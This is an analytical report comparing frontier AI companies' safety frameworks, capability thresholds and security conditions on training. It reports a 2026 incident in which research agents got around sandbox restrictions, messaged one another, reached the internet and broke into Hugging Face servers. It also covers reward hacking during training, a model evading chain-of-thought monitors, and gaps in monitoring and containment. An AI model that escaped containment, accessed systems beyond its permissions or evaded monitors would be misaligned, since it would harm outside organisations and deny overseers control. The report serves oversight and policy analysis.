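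Models may also improve faster on tasks with checkable answers than on other tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the results useful.

The same proportional increase in time horizon can reflect different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

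The trend in time horizons is more dependable than any single estimate of a model's time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% each time. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A developer can use the doubling time to plan how often to test, but needs the less certain horizon estimate to decide whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

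Those readings are least certain for the newest models. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, an estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, up from about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that range covers about 13 months of progress.

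### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind keeps the idea of a buffer but gives no number for it. It sets an alert threshold for each of its Critical Capability Levels, which should warn staff if a model might reach the level before the next full assessment. The alert can be based on expert judgment as well as test scores. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the threshold.

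After a new model's full assessment, staff review various checkpoints of later versions when a post-training run ends. They look at the model's size, origins and scores on general tests, and may also run a light version of the tests for dangerous abilities. If the results show a substantial gain that could undermine the earlier case for the model's safety, staff do another full assessment before external release.

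A check at the end of a post-training run covers the stage at which models increasingly gain their abilities, and it takes fewer resources than a full assessment every time. However, it comes too late for a safeguard that had to be in place during the run. The alert has to come early enough to put that safeguard in place, and outsiders cannot judge whether it will, since Google DeepMind publishes neither a minimum buffer nor a fixed interval between tests. Google DeepMind is not unusual in testing on some kind of schedule, since nine of the twelve company policies that METR compared set out when or how often to test.

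### Acting when a danger cannot be ruled out

A developer can avoid having to locate a threshold exactly by requiring its tests to show that a model is well below it. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required this for each threshold, and if the company could not show it, it would treat the model as having crossed. Anthropic expected there might be a long period in which it could neither show that a model was close to a threshold nor rule out the danger. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that a model needed them.

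To rule out an ability, testers look for a task that anyone with the ability could do and show that the model fails it. In its template, METR recommends that testers try hard to help the model succeed, including by fine-tuning it and giving it whatever tools would help. If a model with all this support still cannot troubleshoot a routine laboratory procedure, it probably cannot guide a novice through a much harder one. If it succeeds, the test is inconclusive and the testers need a harder task.

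Such tests become less useful as models improve. In 2024 Anthropic thought it could rule out automated AI research by showing that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. By early 2026 the estimated time horizon of its best model exceeded that range. Once every new model passes the easy test, the developer cannot rule out the capability in any of them, and the test no longer distinguishes a model just short of the threshold from one far past it. The method works well for triggering the first set of safeguards early, but it helps much less in deciding when the next set is due unless the developer keeps producing harder tests.

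### False alarms and late ones

A false alarm wastes money and time. The developer may pause a training run, make its researchers work under tighter security, or refuse some legitimate requests, but it can reverse all of these measures. A late alarm may allow a theft, which is irreversible.

This difference justifies acting on fairly weak evidence. If a late alarm would do 19 times as much damage as a false one, the developer should act whenever it thinks the chance of having reached the threshold is above 5%, the point at which the expected damage from the two errors is equal. Nobody knows the true ratio, and it varies with the response, since planning a more secure data centre based on a doubtful forecast costs much less than halting a run. A developer can reasonably start planning years ahead but wait for stronger evidence before pausing a run.

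Frequent false alarms still do harm, because they give a company reasons to loosen its rules. Some loosening is legitimate. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic could replace a test it judged too cautious, but only after confirming that the model was not close to the next danger level, and its board had to approve the change before training resumed. Google DeepMind may move an alert if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk remains acceptable. In both cases, the company that wants to continue training decides whether the alarm was false. Under METR's template, an outside organisation would share that decision.

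Anthropic no longer names in advance the tests that will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, saying that it cannot yet do so in much detail. For automated AI research, however, a forecast is now enough. One way to meet that threshold is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress, plausibly due in large part to AI's own contribution to research. If effective compute would normally grow ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at double the rate. When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, it relied on its expectations of future models.

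## What must be in place before and during training?

Anthropic's finding of November 2026 would have put stricter conditions on its training under the policy it had a year earlier, version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. That version also had a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress. To train a model past that threshold, Anthropic would have needed at least security that could stop states from stealing the weights. It had not yet written this security standard, but had promised to do so before training such a model. The current version sets such a condition only in certain competitive situations.

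OpenAI and Google DeepMind still make further development depend on safeguards, each with its own exceptions. All three companies have relied mainly on security at this stage. They differ on how dangerous a model must be before training has to wait and who decides whether security is good enough.

### Security as a condition for further training

In 2023 Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It promised to have the ASL-3 security measures in place "before training" a model dangerous enough to need them. Groups without state backing would then be unlikely to steal the model's weights, and states could do so only at significant expense. Anthropic would also share its training techniques and settings only with staff who needed them, to limit the spread of knowledge about how to build a dangerous model.

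Anthropic explained that "before training" meant "before continuing training beyond when ASL-3 evaluations are triggered", because nobody can be sure before a run whether the model will reach ASL-3. A run could start with ASL-2 security, which was meant to protect against opportunistic attackers. If a test was then triggered and the ASL-3 measures were ready, staff would apply them and continue training. If the measures were not ready, staff would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the model was in fact close to the next level, training could not resume until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place.

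By 2025 Anthropic had added a rule that if a model needed ASL-3 security and could not get it immediately, the company would not train another model of equal or greater ability. Staff would track any new model during pretraining and pause training once its effective compute matched the earlier model's.

Suppose the earlier model has 100 units of effective compute, and a new run will reach 400 units at a steady rate over 100 days. Anthropic could start the run without ASL-3 security, but would have to stop on day 25, when the run reaches 100 units, if the security still wasn't ready. This trigger is convenient because staff can compare the new model with one they have already tested, instead of spending weeks on new tests.

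The comparison can also come too late. The earlier model might have become dangerous at 60 units, before anyone tested it. The new one would then be dangerous from day 15, ten days before the rule stopped the run. Anthropic also defined effective compute by the performance of the pretrained model, so the comparison might not reflect abilities added by better post-training. If a model was just below a threshold, the executive in charge of the policy could, but did not have to, limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase between tests.

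OpenAI has also required security well below its highest threshold. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) required the company to harden its security by the time a model reached "high" risk, measured before any safeguards. The 2025 version requires "appropriate security controls" while a High model is in development. OpenAI lists strict access limits, several layers of defence, round-the-clock monitoring and outside audits. For models that speed up AI research, security is the only safeguard the 2025 framework's table requires at High.

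### Safeguards against harmful use during training

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic considered ASL-3 security "sufficient to continue training", even if its deployment safeguards were not ready. Google DeepMind does not require deployment safeguards for further development either. But if a model could automate AI research, the company requires them before high-risk internal use as well as external release.

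The public cannot send requests to a model in training, so a filter on public requests would serve no purpose at that stage. Developers also need a working model to build and test its safeguards, so they could not follow a rule that required refusal safeguards to be finished before training could continue.

This reasoning works less well for harm that the model causes by itself, which can begin during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's first policy therefore applied its deployment safeguards whenever an ASL-3 model produced outputs, "externally or internally", and counted reinforcement learning as internal use. This meant that reinforcement learning on such a model needed monitoring as well as security. Anthropic would keep logs of the model's inputs and outputs for at least 30 days and monitor them for harmful use or unexpected attempts by the model to act in the real world.

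OpenAI requires this kind of protection at its Critical level, and says its approach there has to withstand both malicious people, inside or outside the company, and a misaligned model. In September 2026 it proposed going further. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

Google DeepMind says it applies safety measures throughout a model's life, including during training. But it does not make further development conditional on them, even for a model that could automate AI research. If such a model could get around its restrictions during reinforcement learning, good protection against theft would not be enough.

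### OpenAI's limits on development

OpenAI's 2023 framework rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. The looser limit for development makes some sense, since far fewer people can use an unreleased model. OpenAI exempted "safety-enhancing development" from this limit so that its researchers could keep working on the problem that had halted training.

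A forecast could trigger the rule. In one of OpenAI's examples, staff discover a much better way of prompting models and now expect the risk from hacking to become "critical" within six months, when a new model finishes training. The company therefore stops training that model until it has safeguards that would bring the risk down to "high". It also strengthens its security against any new attackers the model would attract.

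In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the framework but thought its critical thresholds were too high. For example, one way a model could reach the critical threshold for autonomy was by being able to copy itself out of OpenAI's systems despite the security in place at the time. If OpenAI discovered this ability only by testing a finished checkpoint, limiting further training would do little about the model it already had. Acting on a forecast would avoid this problem only if the forecast came early enough.

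Measuring the risk that remained after safeguards were added was also difficult. OpenAI planned to rerun its tests with the safeguards in place. A model trained to refuse would get a lower score, but someone who stole the model could retrain it to stop refusing. The 2023 rules partly accounted for this by basing security on the risk before safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI called rerunning the tests a "flawed approach" and decided to assess each safeguard separately.

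It also dropped the low and medium grades. Safeguards for a Critical model in development must now "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This is stricter on paper, because a high remaining risk is no longer acceptable, but much depends on what OpenAI considers sufficient.

When OpenAI published these rules in April 2025, it had not yet decided what safeguards a Critical model should have. For biology and AI self-improvement, it therefore instructs staff in its table to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". The entry for cybersecurity is almost identical.

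Read literally, the word "specified" would let OpenAI end the halt by writing a standard, even if it had not built anything that met it. The rest of the framework rules this out by requiring adequate safeguards during development. The company would thus have to decide which safeguards are enough and then put them in place. The entry also leaves unclear whether the halt covers only the model in question, and it does not repeat the 2023 exemption for safety work.

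OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first Critical model.

### Security that Google DeepMind judges adequate

Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each of its Critical Capability Levels, but it can continue developing a model without that level if it judges that "the level of security applied is adequate". For example, it may reach that judgment if its existing security matches or exceeds that of other models with similar abilities or risks, or if the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

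The exception for open release is reasonable, because there is little point in guarding weights that anyone will soon be able to download. The comparison with other models is harder to justify. Suppose Google DeepMind has a model that could fully automate the work of one of Google's AI research teams, a capability for which it recommends SL4, and two rivals keep similar models at SL3. Google DeepMind could call SL3 adequate because its rivals use it too. If the rivals applied the same rule, none of the three would have to move to SL4.

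Google DeepMind argues that its security levels work only if the whole field adopts them. This argument is somewhat persuasive here, but not for a model well ahead of all others. Google DeepMind could still use the exception for such a model, because it offers the comparison only as an example of how it might judge security adequate.

Google DeepMind's framework recommends no specific security level for some less dangerous models. Version 3.1 introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which cover significant risks below the critical thresholds. At the tracked level for AI research and misalignment, the company requires only that it judge its own security adequate.

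### Anthropic's plans and its recommendations to the industry

Anthropic stopped making further training depend on security in February 2026, with version 3.0 of its policy. It now sets out its own plans alongside recommendations for the whole industry, which it says "we cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic worried that if one careful developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

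The recommended security depends on the danger:

- If a model could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, developers should take precautions against opportunistic theft.
- If it could help a well-resourced team create new weapons of this kind, they should have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4".
- They should have about the same level if it could automate research in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons or AI itself.

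Anthropic would adjust the requirement to the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime. Developers within such a regime would not need to protect their weights from one another.

Anthropic had similar ambitions in 2023, when it sketched what ASL-4 might involve. It wanted theft to be prohibitively expensive for states, even with help from many employees and the model itself, and expected this to take years of planning. The main change is that Anthropic no longer has to stop training if it falls short.

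Anthropic's own plans are less demanding. It promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections it has had since 2025. For models that automate AI research, it plans "moonshot" research projects on defending against the best-resourced attackers. It also plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious insiders and training data that conflict with Claude's published constitution. The detailed targets are in a separate roadmap, and Anthropic describes them as "public goals" rather than hard commitments.

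None of these plans has to be complete before a particular training run. But Anthropic must explain in regular risk reports why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and say whether it meets its own recommendations. Outsiders can then learn of a shortfall, though possibly after the training run.

Anthropic has also changed the trigger for its strongest recommendations. In February, the threshold for automated research was a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Since July, Anthropic would not count a speed-up from AI tools if other factors kept the overall rate of progress constant. It could still count the threshold as met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The July change may mean that the SL4 recommendation applies later, even if AI is already doing much of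 the research.

The argument about careless rivals is strongest when a safeguard requires a long pause. A company that finishes its security before it needs it does not have to pause, so competition is a weaker reason to drop a condition that can be met by starting early. Anthropic partly accepts this, since it promises to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever others do. SL4 is a harder case because it may take years to build, and models may reach the threshold before it is ready. A company bound by the old rule would then have to pause and fall behind, or break its promise.

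### Before a run or partway through it

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template published in August, makes the strongest link between development and risk. Under the template, a developer may develop, release or use a model only if it judges the corresponding risk acceptable. METR wrote the template from the point of view of a "hypothetical frontier AI developer", based it mainly on the European Union's code of practice, and does not necessarily consider it ideal.

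The template calls for SL3 security "before developing" a model that reaches its danger levels for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, or AI research, so the developer has to predict when its models will reach them. A model reaches the AI research level when it can complete half of the machine learning projects that take an expert at least eight hours, or can more than double the speed of researchers' work. By early 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of software tasks that take an expert around 12 hours, so a developer using this template would probably have needed SL3 by then.

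METR also includes safeguards in the training process. A developer would filter hazardous chemical and biological information out of the data before training, because by the time a test shows a dangerous capability, the model will already have learned from that data. To reduce the risk of sabotage, the developer would also avoid reinforcement learning tasks that reward sabotage-like behavior and keep the model's written reasoning clear enough to monitor.

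METR's template also makes a security exception for models less capable than one already available for download. This is narrower than Google DeepMind's comparison with other companies. A thief gains little from stealing a model when a better one can be downloaded, but could gain a great deal from stealing a model from one of several companies with equally poor security.

Few of the companies' rules clearly apply before a training run begins. One is Anthropic's standing minimum, which in 2025 was ASL-2 security for every model and is now a promise to maintain its ASL-3 protections. OpenAI's rule for a model that it forecasts will reach Critical can also apply before training if the forecast comes early enough. Anthropic's former conditions for ASL-3 could stop a run only partway through, after a test or a comparison with an earlier model. Google DeepMind's condition likewise applies once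 it has found that a model reaches a threshold.

Rules that apply partway through a training run work only if someone checks the model in time. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. The 2025 version of its policy focuses on models it is about to deploy. OpenAI will also examine a checkpoint during development, but only if its forecasts and threat analysis suggest the unreleased model could pose a severe risk. Google DeepMind requires a full assessment only before a new model's first external release, so a model could finish its main training run before the company finds that the run needed stronger security.

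The table compares the rules for training as written, leaving out commitments that depend on competitors.

| Policy | Trigger | Safeguard | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1 (2023) | A test warns that a model is near ASL-3 | ASL-3 security; monitoring if the model produces outputs | Partway through a run, before training continues |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | A model in pretraining matches one that needs ASL-3 security | ASL-3 security | Partway through a run, before training continues |
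| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | A model could help create new chemical or biological weapons, or automate key research | Company plans; security near SL4 recommended for the industry | No fixed training stage |
| OpenAI, 2023 | High risk before safeguards, actual or forecast | Hardened security | By the time the model reaches High |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Critical risk before safeguards, actual or forecast | Measures that reduce the remaining risk to High or lower | Before further development, except safety work |
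| OpenAI, 2025 | High capability | Security controls that meet the High standard | During development |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Critical capability, actual or forecast | Safeguards and security that sufficiently minimize the risk; a halt until OpenAI specifies the standard | During development, including before a run if the forecast is early enough |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (2026) | An assessment finds that a model has reached a critical level | The recommended security, or other security the company judges adequate | Before further development |
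| METR, template (2025) | The developer expects a model to reach a listed danger level for cyberattacks, weapons or AI research | SL3 security; filtered training data for chemical and biological risks | Before developing the model |

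## What happened when OpenAI's development-stage rule was first triggered?

OpenAI's rule for Critical models first applied to a model in August 2026. By then the company had already halted some training because, in July, a different model had got out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The two episodes overlapped and led to many of the same safeguards, so the rule explains only part of what OpenAI did that summer.

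### The breach of Hugging Face's systems

In May and June 2026, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train several research models that it did not plan to release. In many of the training environments, the agents were not allowed to use the internet or contact one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around both restrictions by exploiting shared internal software. One agent left a note for others on 12 May, and another reached the internet two weeks later. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who led the security response in early July did not understand its significance.

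Another warning came on 27 June. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the shared software. Security staff rebuilt it and the tests resumed, but by 8 July agents had found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet.

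The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and agents stuck on these tasks began looking for answers in other organisations' systems. From 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and into OpenAI's own research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert three days later, and on 20 July its staff connected the activity to the Hugging Face breach.

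OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to one internal research model, about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of Astra. Sol played a smaller part. At first OpenAI published few details, and Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes the pressure to explain more. The head of Hugging Face called for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI released a full technical report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own investigation of the models' behavior the same day.

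OpenAI had run the test with reduced safeguards to find out what the models could do. It had left out the product's filters and standard instructions, and its monitors for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out while it works, did not cover these tests. In September, OpenAI concluded from retrospective testing that the production safeguards it had at the time would have prevented the incident. In one follow-up test, models were over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. OpenAI also found that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

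These findings are plausible, but OpenAI reached them in hindsight, and during the investigation it had improved its monitors' ability to spot exactly this kind of behavior. An alert also helps only if staff act on it, and on 27 June they had let the test continue. OpenAI could not have kept every production safeguard on, because testers cannot measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to try. Monitoring and isolation avoid this problem because testers can let a model attempt its task while they watch it and keep it away from other people's computers.

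The trouble also began before the test. During one training run, agents increasingly searched their environment for hidden files and evaluation code, and some received rewards after cheating in this way. OpenAI thinks this may have made the research model more likely to use similar techniques later. Safeguards that started only with the final tests would have missed the training that may have taught the model this behavior.

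The rule for Critical models, the highest threshold, did not cover this case. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, and the research model was not rated Critical because Astra was the first model to receive that designation. For models rated High, the framework required only security during development. A model that OpenAI had not rated Critical therefore caused the kind of harm that the development-stage rule exists to prevent.

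### From "cannot rule out" to release

Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face breach. In early August, while OpenAI was still tightening its research security, tests over several days showed that Astra was much better at hacking than earlier models. On the night of 6 August, staff concluded that they could not rule out a Critical level of ability in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

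OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the finding the next day. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter controls and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of its hacking abilities.

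On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra, was still on hold while researchers did smaller-scale training and tests to check the models' behavior and the safeguards. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

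OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because that test's answers may have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra used two previously unknown flaws while solving it. In tests led by experts, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, with tighter limits on who could use its strongest hacking abilities.

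### The new safeguards and their cost

OpenAI now required stronger sandboxes for work that runs model-written code. It separated risky work from the internet so that a single compromised program should not be enough to let a model out. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced staff's standing access to sensitive systems. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company encrypted checkpoints for Astra and similar models, which makes a stolen copy useless without the key.

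The monitoring starts with detectors that use little computing power and inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass suspicious cases to slower, more capable AI investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system surfaces a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An hour may pass between the system surfacing a concern and staff pausing the work. That would have been quick enough for the July breach, which unfolded over days, but a faster attack could do its damage within the hour.

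OpenAI also changed how it trains its most capable models, penalizing unsafe behavior in more situations and rewarding models for stopping when a task is broken or impossible. It reported that in a simulation based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI had designed this test around an incident it already understood, so the result is weaker evidence about new forms of misbehavior.

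According to OpenAI, monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. Inference is the computation a model uses to produce its outputs, and it is only part of the computation in a training run. If half of a reinforcement learning run's computation goes on the model's attempts at tasks, monitoring all of them adds about 10% to the total. The share varies widely between kinds of work. OpenAI also moved staff to security and alignment and reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figures for these.

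### What prompted each pause

OpenAI has not always separated the two reasons for its pauses. On 18 August it cited both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons to slow down, but on 1 September it linked the two-week pause to the incident. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) also dates OpenAI's first halt to July. The two-week pause therefore probably began before the Astra finding, in which case the Critical rule cannot have caused it. The pause did cover some of Astra's training.

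The table groups the measures by their most likely cause.

| Measure | When | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping frontier models in research systems from running code or using tools with possible internet access | Right after OpenAI connected its models to the breach | Hugging Face incident |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Probably from July | Hugging Face incident |
| Monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | By 18 August | Hugging Face incident |
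| Pause of Astra work that did not meet the new controls | From 7 August | Critical rule |
| Monitoring of all other uses of Astra with tools | From 7 August | Critical rule |
| Strictest security for work on Astra and other cyber models | By 18 August | Critical rule |
| Hold on the largest reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Both |

According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI stressed that its new measures were not just a reaction to the breach but part of a general tightening as models became more capable. That explanation fits the measures specific to Astra, but the broadest changes, which applied to models below the Critical threshold, would be hard to explain without the breach. So at most part of the August slowdown is evidence that capability thresholds work.

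### Did the safeguards come in time?

OpenAI had been strengthening its research systems since the breach, so before 7 August it already had some of the safeguards it would need for a Critical model. But it must have lacked others it considered necessary, since it paused work on Astra. Eleven days later, a significant number of tasks involving Astra were still waiting for the new controls.

Nobody knows exactly when Astra first reached the Critical level. It may have been before the August tests, since Axios reports that a model from the same family was already in testing on 19 July. That day, the model found material other agents had left behind and used it to create an administrator account in OpenAI's systems. The incident shows that a model from the Astra family was running inside OpenAI before the 7 August controls existed, but not that this model was Critical.

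OpenAI had also had time to prepare. Its framework had left the safeguards for a Critical model undecided since April 2025. In February 2026, the company released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and six months later it was still deciding what a Critical model would require. Part of the August delay arose because OpenAI had not done that work earlier.

OpenAI acted earlier than a literal reading of the rule required. It did so when it could no longer rule out the danger, 25 days before the formal designation. If it had waited for certainty, Astra would have been under weaker controls for most of August.

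It is harder to decide whether OpenAI obeyed the framework's instruction to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. On a strict reading, all further development of Astra should have stopped on 7 August. OpenAI stopped only the work that did not meet the new controls, and some training and testing continued. OpenAI could argue that the halt applies to a model that reaches Critical, and that on 7 August it had not yet concluded that Astra did. It could also argue that it had specified the new controls, so work that met them could proceed.

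Neither defence is fully convincing. Under the first, a company can avoid the halt by delaying the formal designation until its safeguards are finished. The second requires a complete standard, but on 18 August OpenAI described requirements that it had defined over the preceding weeks and had only "started implementing". Still, a total halt might have been counterproductive. Researchers needed a working model to test whether the safeguards held, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. Restoring the 2023 exemption for such work would have made the August decisions easier to justify, though it would not have covered ordinary training.

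OpenAI says it slowed down, strengthened its protections and released Astra only once they sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* doubted that the pause would survive commercial pressure and pointed out that there was no referee. The pause did produce real safeguards, which is evidence that it was not only for show. But OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the first warning and two days after the designation, and OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were good enough.

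Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the kinds of misbehavior that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This was hard to accept because, in the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

### A second halt and a rule for every training run

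OpenAI stopped training again within weeks of releasing Astra. On 20 September, an agent on a training task that involved searching found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Staff stopped the work after two and a half hours. If this was the most serious kind of alert, they took five times as long as the August rules allowed.

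According to the same report, OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. But Condon dates the decision to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. OpenAI promised to resume only once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, and it expected to have to pause again in future. Like the July halt, this one followed misbehavior by models rather than a test showing that a model had crossed a threshold.

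On 28 September, during the halt, OpenAI published the guidelines that call for safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The timing rule would then also cover a model like the one that broke into Hugging Face, because every frontier run would need a written argument that it is safe, whether or not staff had found the model to be Critical.

卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the process would work. The training team explains how it will train the model to behave, contain it and monitor it. Another staff member then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the documents, and any one of them can veto the run. Staff must also have a plan ready for pausing every affected run in case they later discover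 a problem that could undermine the argument, such as a new security flaw. Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

The automatic pause deals with alerts that nobody answers, but on 27 June staff answered and made the wrong decision. The individual vetoes and the dissent report may help more with such mistakes, because a doubtful run no longer goes ahead just because most people are comfortable with it. However, everyone with a veto works for OpenAI and shares its interest in finishing the run. OpenAI was implementing the guidelines internally when it published them, but it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it cannot yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

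### Research cut off from the internet

By November OpenAI had reorganised its research systems around containment. Its account of 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk*, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. At the research stage, OpenAI does not think it can rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. According to 日本時事新聞, it gives three reasons for strict controls there:

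- The models have not yet completed the safety training and reviews they need for release.
- Research can use much larger set-ups than the public gets, such as 10,000 agents working together on a famous mathematical problem about the flow of fluids.
- Training involves huge numbers of actions that no person checks one by one.

OpenAI therefore trains its frontier models offline. Sandboxes limit what a model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computers, and barriers around the whole cluster block internet access. OpenAI also monitors all inference by frontier models in research. If the monitoring system detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts security staff and stops the work automatically.

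A central "Control Room" can also halt models' output within 35 seconds of an instruction. It acts on the systems that run the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into an experiment. In 35 seconds, 10,000 agents that each act once every five seconds can take 70,000 actions. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. The automatic stop is the more important improvement, though, because in September the two and a half hours between the start of the review and the stop mattered far more than a delay of seconds.

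OpenAI has reason not to depend on any single layer. Its *Safety overview* reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, and could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. Containment has weaknesses too. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that when OpenAI used its strongest models to attack its new defences, the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. These findings suggest that a safeguard that is adequate when a run starts may become inadequate as models improve.

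OpenAI has not yet made these practices settled policy. In August it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, and at the end of September it was still working on a framework for training runs. As of early December 2026 there was no confirmed replacement for the April 2025 version, so that version's wording on Critical models is still the best guide to what OpenAI has formally promised.

OpenAI has meanwhile proposed a rule for the whole industry, described in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before taking AI past each of a series of agreed limits. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. Like Anthropic, OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone may lose ground to competitors. The proposal does not yet specify where the first limit would lie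 or how a developer would pass the check.

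## What must be in place before internal use?

OpenAI's models leave their isolated research systems when staff start using them for everyday work. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible public release.

A model used inside the company can often reach systems that no customer can, and it may help build later models. Without these risks, internal use would need lighter safeguards than public release, and most of them could wait, because the model would have a few thousand trusted users instead of millions of strangers.

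### Why use by staff is a stage of its own

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) identifies three differences between internal and external use: how the developer sets up the model, what the model can access, and how much depends on its work. Staff may use a version with fewer restrictions than the product.

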